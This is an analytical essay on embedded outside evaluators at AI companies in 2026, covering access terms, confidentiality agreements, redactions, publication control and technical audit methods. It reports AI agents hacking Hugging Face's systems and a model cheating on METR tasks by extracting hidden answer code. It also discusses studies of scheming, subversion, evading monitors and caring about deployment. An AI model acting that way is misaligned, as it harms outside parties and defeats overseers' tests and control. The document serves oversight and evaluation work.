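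Outside evaluators can do some of this work remotely. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the leading companies could have repeated that experiment. Instead, OpenAI sent outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed the experiment in response to their advice, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This worked because the assessors had a narrow question and OpenAI knew which documents they needed. Remote reviewers are in a much weaker position when the company doesn't realise that they need a particular document.

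### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved. This gave them at most 18 person-days, or about two and a half per question. The newspapers suing OpenAI spent more than 18 person-days just searching its training data.

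Records can show what the agents did and in what order, but to find out why, researchers usually need to run the model again under changed conditions. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes several such experiments. Most of them use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model is trained further on invented documents until it behaves as if their contents were true.

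In one proposed experiment, the documents describe a new law under which hacking an outside company leads to an investigation of the model and possibly its deletion. The researchers would see whether the model still hacks. If it stopped, it would seem to be considering consequences for itself, but if it continued, it might be pursuing its task or a reward regardless of them.

Another experiment would make the model believe that one action earns a reward in training while another gets it deployed. If the model gave up the reward, it would apparently care about being deployed. According to the post, caring about deployment is not necessarily bad, but some seriously misaligned goals would require it. Researchers could also test whether the model sabotages safety research. All of this work requires query access to the model, and much of it requires fine-tuning, so the three investigators could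 not have done it on the main model even with more time.

An investigation of one breach also cannot show how many others there were. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who once led Anthropic's alignment evaluations team, said in September that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). An evaluator limited to agreed questions about Hugging Face would have had no reason to look for any others.

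### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to do the same but said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

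OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, also using the phrase "employee-like access". By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field.

Employee-level access has no fixed meaning, and companies restrict their most sensitive files to a few people. But employees can usually search internal documents, read discussions between colleagues, and ask someone in another team what a file means. They can also investigate something odd without first explaining to management what they expect to find. Giving auditors the same access would largely solve the problem of having to ask for records without knowing they exist.

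On 18 September, more than 100 AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems, had organised it. As Vennavally-Rao reports, the signatories wanted evaluators to review the following:

- AI systems and any incidents of real-world harm
- how companies train, deploy and oversee their models
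- how companies run their safeguards

Duvenaud, who signed the letter, also wanted evaluators to have deep access, no conflicts of interest, protection from retaliation and freedom from political capture. Retaliation is a concern when a company can decline to invite an evaluator back.

OpenAI published its own priorities four days later, as described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would mainly examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide the work by expertise.

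Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims. This approach gives evaluators a basis for requesting access, because a company that claims its models never attempted sabotage during internal use must have some record of that use. The approach works less well for risks the company has made no claims about. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making important decisions.

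### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's analysis of the risks, though it can require some redactions.

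Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It requires them to have expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

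Three weeks later, METR published its first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The speed-up is significant, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Much of the key evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic had most of it redacted, so readers cannot judge for themselves.

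METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and disagreed with part of the company's assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic on this, because whether the models had crossed the threshold depends on how fast work is going inside the company.

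### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops methods for understanding what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI said it would give each of them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for Apollo, METR and Goodfire. Other terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

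| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in one training run; later, probably OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Team members approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
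| Models | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with unedited reasoning | Model internals |
| Data and records | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Training and test transcripts, monitoring records for the run | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | — |
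| Code | Not in the announced list | Not in the announced list | Not in the announced list | Brings its own analysis platform |
| Staff contact | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | — | — | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Payment | — | None for risk assessments | None; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace | — |
| Further requests | Can ask to speak to more employees | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run | OpenAI decides | — |

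OpenAI names source code among the resources assessors may receive, but the more specific lists for Apollo, METR and Transluce do not include it. This could be a serious gap for an evaluator studying training, because the code determines which behaviour the company rewards. A written description of the scoring rules may leave out a mistake that is obvious in the code.

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a score determines which behaviour becomes more likely. METR can choose its own searches and experiments, but only on that run and within agreed resource limits. METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

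Transluce will examine how well the tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It may use some of its own tools on the models. It can request more access, and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

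Goodfire's work looks less like an audit because its researchers will mainly help OpenAI improve safety during training, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find faults that nobody else would, but a customer who wants an independent check on OpenAI should rely more on the other three.

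Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which no law required OpenAI to run, but says they fall short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, made in an accord with the White House.

### Desks, approval and conflicts

The Transluce agreement describes embedded evaluation in the most detail. OpenAI provides a temporary workspace, and the evaluators use OpenAI's devices and infrastructure, so the files can stay on the company's machines. This reduces the risk of a leak.

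A company that supplies the evaluators' computers can also log what the evaluators open and search for, and may be able to infer what they suspect. The company needs some logging for security, but an agreement could give its security team access to the logs and deny access to the staff whose work is under review.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, since a team could otherwise include someone about to join a competitor, but they are broad enough that OpenAI could use them as an excuse to reject a critic. Rejecting critics this way would be harder if OpenAI gave a short written reason for each refusal and the evaluator could publish it without naming the person.

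OpenAI also has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In a conflict disclosure, evaluators typically report ties that could bias their judgement, such as shares in the company, a recent job there or a partner who works there. Cooling-off periods delay moves between evaluators and AI companies. They protect the company's secrets and make the findings more credible, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company soon has a reason to be lenient.

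The right length for the ban is hard to choose in such a small field, because several years would discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators and a few weeks would hardly affect anyone's plans.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, they first try to settle it through Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is supposed to be independent of management, which makes it a better judge than the executives. But it is still part of the organisation under review, and it would have to rule quickly to be useful in a six-week pilot.

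### Talking to staff

In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers denied the accusation. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

Companies must be able to enforce confidentiality, and an employee who gives an outsider secret files without permission can expect to be fired. But even if the accusation against these three was justified, other employees may now avoid harmless conversations with evaluators because they are unsure what the company allows. OpenAI would protect both itself and its staff by setting clear rules on who may discuss what.

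Apollo's evaluators can talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a problem therefore cannot say much without the company learning of it. Employees with serious concerns are probably the most likely to be deterred.

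Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such interviews "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that none of the four could read staff Slack messages.

Access to the company's Slack would be useful to evaluators because staff may discuss failures there that never reach a formal report. Slack also contains much that evaluators do not need, including personal matters and product secrets. A company could reasonably keep some channels closed but give evaluators a search tool for the channels on training, monitoring and incidents.

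OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and they can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". This may be true, but it does not answer Von Arx's complaint, because an evaluator can be given a very sensitive model and still not know what to ask about it.

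### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo Research had previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the pilot, Apollo planned to check four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods used to align and control it or its successors. Apollo wants every developer to be able to claim that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind it.

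In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI interpreted Apollo's whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while discussions continued. Faisal quotes both statements, along with a comment to Axios by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

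Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than the company had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised. Nightingale considered the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's conclusion follows for most of the claims. Developers usually train a model in several stages. An evaluator who sees only one stage might find that it rewarded subversion, which would refute the claim about training. But if the evaluator finds no such reward, another stage could still have included one, and training records cannot show what the model did later when employees used it.

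OpenAI's reply may be consistent with this. Its November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and said the first would include access to "selected" models and checkpoints. Chen was also talking about initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with limited access and expand it later. METR's first assessment is also limited to a single run, which OpenAI said when it announced the pilot.

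However, the first stage as announced sounds broader than part of one model's training. OpenAI referred to models in the plural, public and unreleased, as well as monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Starting small would also use up a good part of a four-month pilot. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing which models and training stages Apollo will see and when, using code names if necessary.

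EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms it was accepting did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had also insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might have learned only that Apollo had spent four months at OpenAI and found nothing alarming. On 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

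### Depth, independence and breadth

Studying one training run in depth can be a good use of an evaluator's time, but it depends on picking the right run. Suppose a company has made 20 training runs and one of them taught a model to deceive. The chance of finding the problem is

(chance that the evaluator examines the bad run) × (chance of spotting the problem there).

If one of 20 runs has a problem, a deep examination of one run picked at random, using a method that detects the problem 90% of the time, has a 4.5% chance of finding it (1/20 × 0.9). A lighter check of all 20 runs that detects it only 30% of the time has a 30% chance. But if the evaluator has good reason to think there is a 50% chance that the problem is in the largest run, a deep examination of that run has a 45% chance of finding it.

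METR's assignment at OpenAI covers only one run, but it is the largest, which makes it a plausible place to look for problems. A review would be much less reassuring if a company picked a small run that it already knew to be clean.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a broader effort, a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would escape their developers' control. A study of this kind can show whether one company's safeguards are weaker than its competitors', which six people inside Anthropic cannot do, but those six are more likely to find a problem that Anthropic has missed.

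Evaluators who work closely with a company may also become less independent. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR disclosed these ties and the fact that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside.

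METR's finances are easier to defend. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not remove the bias that can come from an evaluator's friendships.

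METR's November review is some evidence against Gyges, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would probably have left this out. But this is a single case, and the disagreement was fairly mild. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

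Outsiders also have trouble repeating an embedded evaluation. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR misreads a confidential document at Anthropic, no outside researcher can check the original and correct the mistake. A second embedded team could, but it would have to come from the same small pool of specialists. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue research that anyone can check.

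A shortage of evaluators may soon limit embedded evaluation as much as companies' reluctance does. METR's six people at Anthropic make up 12% to 29% of its staff, which is estimated at 21 to 50. It has also agreed to work at OpenAI. The signatories of the September letter want evaluators in every frontier company. If five companies each hosted four teams of six, they would need 120 people, a large share of a field that employs a few hundred.

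## Confidentiality agreements and control over publication

An evaluator who works inside a company learns far more than they can publish, because before starting they sign a confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, that sets what they may later tell others. Two teams with the same level of access could publish very different reports if one company may remove only its trade secrets from the report and the other may remove anything it has not already made public.

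### Clause by clause

An auditor checking the claim that a company tested a model before any employee used it might find that engineers had the model on 3 March and the test ran on 19 March, which would disprove the claim. Several clauses of the agreement affect whether the public learns about those dates.

The definition of confidential information matters most. A narrow definition might list only weights, training methods and data sources, which would leave the auditor free to publish other details. A broad one covers everything the company has not published. At Anthropic this autumn, METR worked under broad terms that let the company redact any non-public information. Most NDAs exclude information that is already public, or that the recipient already had or worked out independently. An auditor can therefore normally publish what they find by testing the public product, even if they have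 also read confidential files about it.

A clause on permitted use typically lets the auditor use the material only for the audit, so they cannot mention it to another client. Evaluators need internal rules to comply. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Their colleagues may not know which developer the researchers are working with. The clause should have an exception for emergencies, because an auditor who discovers an attack in progress may need to warn the victim before the company approves the message.

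Companies usually want to read the report before it is published. Auditors can allow this without requiring the company's approval. METR, for example, sent the participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* one week before publication and told them it was a notice, not a request for approval, though it made minor edits after they commented. If the company has to approve the text, it can stop the report by not answering. A deadline after which the auditor may publish anyway would prevent this.

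Redaction clauses differ mainly in what they allow a company to remove. A clause covering all non-public information lets the company remove details such as unpublished dates without justification, whereas under a clause limited to intellectual property, the same cuts would be hard to justify because dates don't help a rival build a model. The agreement can also require the company to give a reason for each cut and mark it visibly in the text, so that readers at least know where something is missing.

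Some agreements delay publication while the company repairs a fault. Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments give developers time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is sensible for a new jailbreak, since criminals could use it as soon as they read about it, and security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days for the same reason. A delay makes little sense for the two dates. The company cannot change past events, so waiting would only let it announce the news on its own terms. An agreement could limit the waiting period to faults that someone could exploit, and require the report to describe the model as it was before the repair.

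If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take the dispute through the same channels as a dispute over access, up to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. Where an agreement sets no deadline for resolving such disputes, delay favours the company, because the disputed passage stays unpublished until the dispute is resolved.

Readers depend heavily on the clause that lets auditors describe the limits of their work. With it, an auditor who had to leave out the dates can still say that the company removed something and that the omission affects the conclusion. Without it, the published report might discuss only the quality of the test, and readers would assume that the timing was fine.

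### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

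The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the talks covered having company employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

A ban on working at two companies does little harm if it applies only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others could have replaced it at the company it turned down. Observers are more worrying because they could reveal to the company what an evaluator suspects, as search logs could. An audit could adopt the rule from the New York Times case, where Microsoft may watch inspectors only to prevent copying or recording.

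Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. Stan reports that OpenAI usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

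Anthropic concedes a good deal in its reply. A new firm may misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct the mistake by commenting on the draft or responding publicly, without a right to approve the report. OpenAI's reply is closer to what the company promised in September. But removing one sentence with the dates of a safety test could matter more than removing ten pages about hardware, so the length of a cut is a poor guide to its importance.

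### The terms in practice

Published terms vary a lot, even between evaluators working with the same company. The table compares four agreements, including the one under which METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Evaluator and subject | Company's control before publication | What may stay out | What the evaluator can say about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | METR explained the approval and OpenAI's power to block |
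| METR, AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research, subversion by OpenAI's models | OpenAI can redact, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential material, and what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it | The conditions and limits of its work |
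| Transluce, OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI gets the report early and can request redactions | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's communications staff helped review METR's draft report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which looks bad because their job is to protect the company's reputation. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions or soften any language because of the review. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, but it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

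OpenAI seems to have kept to the understanding, since it approved an unflattering post reporting that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR therefore relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If the scores were non-public, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing that conclusion. The conclusion was reassuring, so OpenAI had little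 reason to block it, and the case does not show how OpenAI would have treated an alarming one.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo accepts redaction of confidential material but not the removal of findings for being unfavourable. An unfavourable finding will often also be confidential, so OpenAI could remove it for being unfavourable and cite confidentiality as the reason. The cleanest solution is to redact the details and keep the finding. A sentence such as "the monitor missed several attempts at sabotage" gives customers important information without revealing how the monitor works.

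Apollo also needs an attestation from OpenAI, a formal statement that something is true, before it can publish what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. The engineer may be misremembering, and an attestation would give readers a statement that OpenAI is accountable for. But OpenAI could also decline to attest, or word the attestation so narrowly that it leaves out the engineer's point. Readers would be better protected if Apollo could always report that it had asked for an attestation and not received one.

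Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because much of the case for embedding evaluators rests on risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers and the released models did not, its public report would cover only the released models, though the board's committee would receive the full findings.

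### METR's report on Anthropic

How much AI speeds up a company's own research matters for safety because people may have less time to notice and correct mistakes if AI helps build its successors. Competitors would also like to know this. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps between intellectual property and evidence about risk can lead to arguments and redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the clearest example so far.

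The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on headcount, AI use and computing power, as well as test scores for unreleased models. They also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

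METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

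Some of this was new to outsiders. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis, which gives them some idea how much faster Anthropic is improving, but they have much less evidence about why, or whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who expects a chip shortage to slow progress soon cannot see how METR dealt with that possibility.

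The share of the acceleration due to AI is just as hard to check. On the simplest reading, a company moving at twice its old pace makes an extra year of progress every year, and if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it contributes 0.8 of that extra year. With the same 80% share, AI would contribute 0.24 of a year at 1.3 times the old pace and 1.6 years at three times. A government deciding whether to restrict AI-driven research would want to know which figure is closest.

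Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. This is possible, but METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so a reader with full access might have been less certain of the conclusion.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but only someone who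 had read the private version could have seen how close the estimate was to two. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR point this out.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September against relying on private evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that outsiders could cleanly verify. Evaluators therefore have to rely largely on judgement, and the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot inspect. The researchers' uncertainty about the redacted evidence in the November report fits her argument well.

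### Statements, private copies and referees

The easiest remedy is to state what the company removed and whether it matters. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Such statements also depend on what the evaluator considers important. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR accepted the removal of several interesting details that supported its key claims. It did not mention these cuts in its redaction statements because it did not judge them relevant enough, a decision it called subjective. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of the exercise, which included a "silent exit option" for participants.

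Another remedy is to give the full report to someone who can act on it. OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's complete findings and may be able to make management respond, but customers and governments will not know what the committee read.

On 27 November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the refusal, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will treat it as confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

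Byrne is right that these are separate questions. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently trusts some outsiders to keep it confidential. But it could reasonably doubt that a committee of politicians would be the safest group to hold training data and forecasts, or the best qualified to interpret them. As a compromise, the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model security, could read the full version and advise the committee.

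A company can also ask an outside reviewer to judge its redactions, and METR has reviewed those in Anthropic's own risk reports. METR (2025) found that the redactions in a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models were justified on balance and accurately marked. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions and also asked whether any affected its disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. One of these contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic made the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the stated reason should also have included operational security.

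A referee who reviews only marked redactions will miss anything the company left out of the report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a February report from Anthropic that had no specific redactions for METR to judge. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as a survey of how staff used AI, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit that evidence. A referee's assignment should cover such omissions too. METR could hardly be neutral about cuts to its own November report, so Anthropic would need a different referee for those.

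The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the September letter calling for embedded evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements without piecing the terms together from announcements and footnotes. Evaluators can also point to the shared minimum in negotiations, which is easier than arguing for each clause alone. But a company can still refuse the conditions and look for a less demanding evaluator.

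### What a reader can infer

Redactions are only weak evidence that a company is hiding bad news, because a company with a valuable training method would want to keep it secret whether or not its models were safe. Anthropic also let METR publish conclusions that White's letter calls serious. Anthropic may have had mixed motives, since a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation might not mind investors learning that it is improving twice as fast.

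A clean report can be more misleading than a heavily redacted one. Suppose 20% of companies have a certain serious problem, auditors find it 80% of the time when it is there, and they never report it when it is not. Let *m* be the chance that a company with the problem still gets a clean report. The chance that a company with a clean report has the problem is then

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

If companies cannot interfere, *m* is 0.2 and the chance is about 5%. If they quietly remove half of the problems that auditors find, *m* is 0.6 and the chance is 13%. If they quietly remove all of them, *m* is 1 and the chance is 20%, the same as before the audit. If the auditor can say that the company removed something important, the chance falls back to about 5%, because the report no longer looks clean.

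Readers need the auditor's statement about redactions to judge whether a lack of bad findings is reassuring. They can infer nothing about OpenAI's internal-only models from Transluce's public report, because Transluce may not publish its results on them.

METR's report on Anthropic deserves more trust because METR could say what was missing and disagreed with the company in public. Readers who trust METR's judgement can use its range of 1.3 to 3. Those who want to rely only on evidence they can examine can use the benchmark analysis, which gives 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

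## Testing without handing over the model or the data

Technical safeguards can keep auditors from learning some of a company's secrets, while confidentiality agreements and redactions restrict what auditors can repeat. An auditor can often answer questions about a model, a dataset or a set of chat logs without holding a copy of it. Five arrangements make this possible, and they differ in what leaves the company and what the auditor has to take on trust.

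| Arrangement | What leaves the company | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Graded access over an interface | Outputs and any internal signals the company agrees to return | That the company runs the agreed model and does not reuse the test questions |
| Secure room or company device | The auditor's notes and approved extracts | That the computer shows all the relevant files |
| Remote query | One approved answer | That the company runs the code on the real, complete data |
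| Secure enclave | An encrypted model that only the enclave can read, then a signed result | The chip maker, whoever verifies the chip's signature, and the software inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A short code that identifies the model or data, a result and a proof | The cryptography, and that the company supplied the right files |

### Graded access over an interface

In the simplest arrangement, the company gives the auditor a special account on the programming interface that customers already use. The account might have a higher query limit, fewer filters, and extra functions such as word probabilities or fine-tuning.

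It can also let the auditor run white-box tools on its servers. Tlaie and Farrell describe several, including steering vectors. A steering vector *v* is a list of numbers that represents a trait, such as caution, inside the model. While the model is working on an answer, the auditor's tool changes the activations *h* at one layer to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. By repeating the same prompts with different values of α, the auditor can measure how much the trait affects the answers. Another tool erases a concept, such as gender, from the activations. If a hiring model's recommendations then change, the model was probably using gender, even if no application mentioned it.

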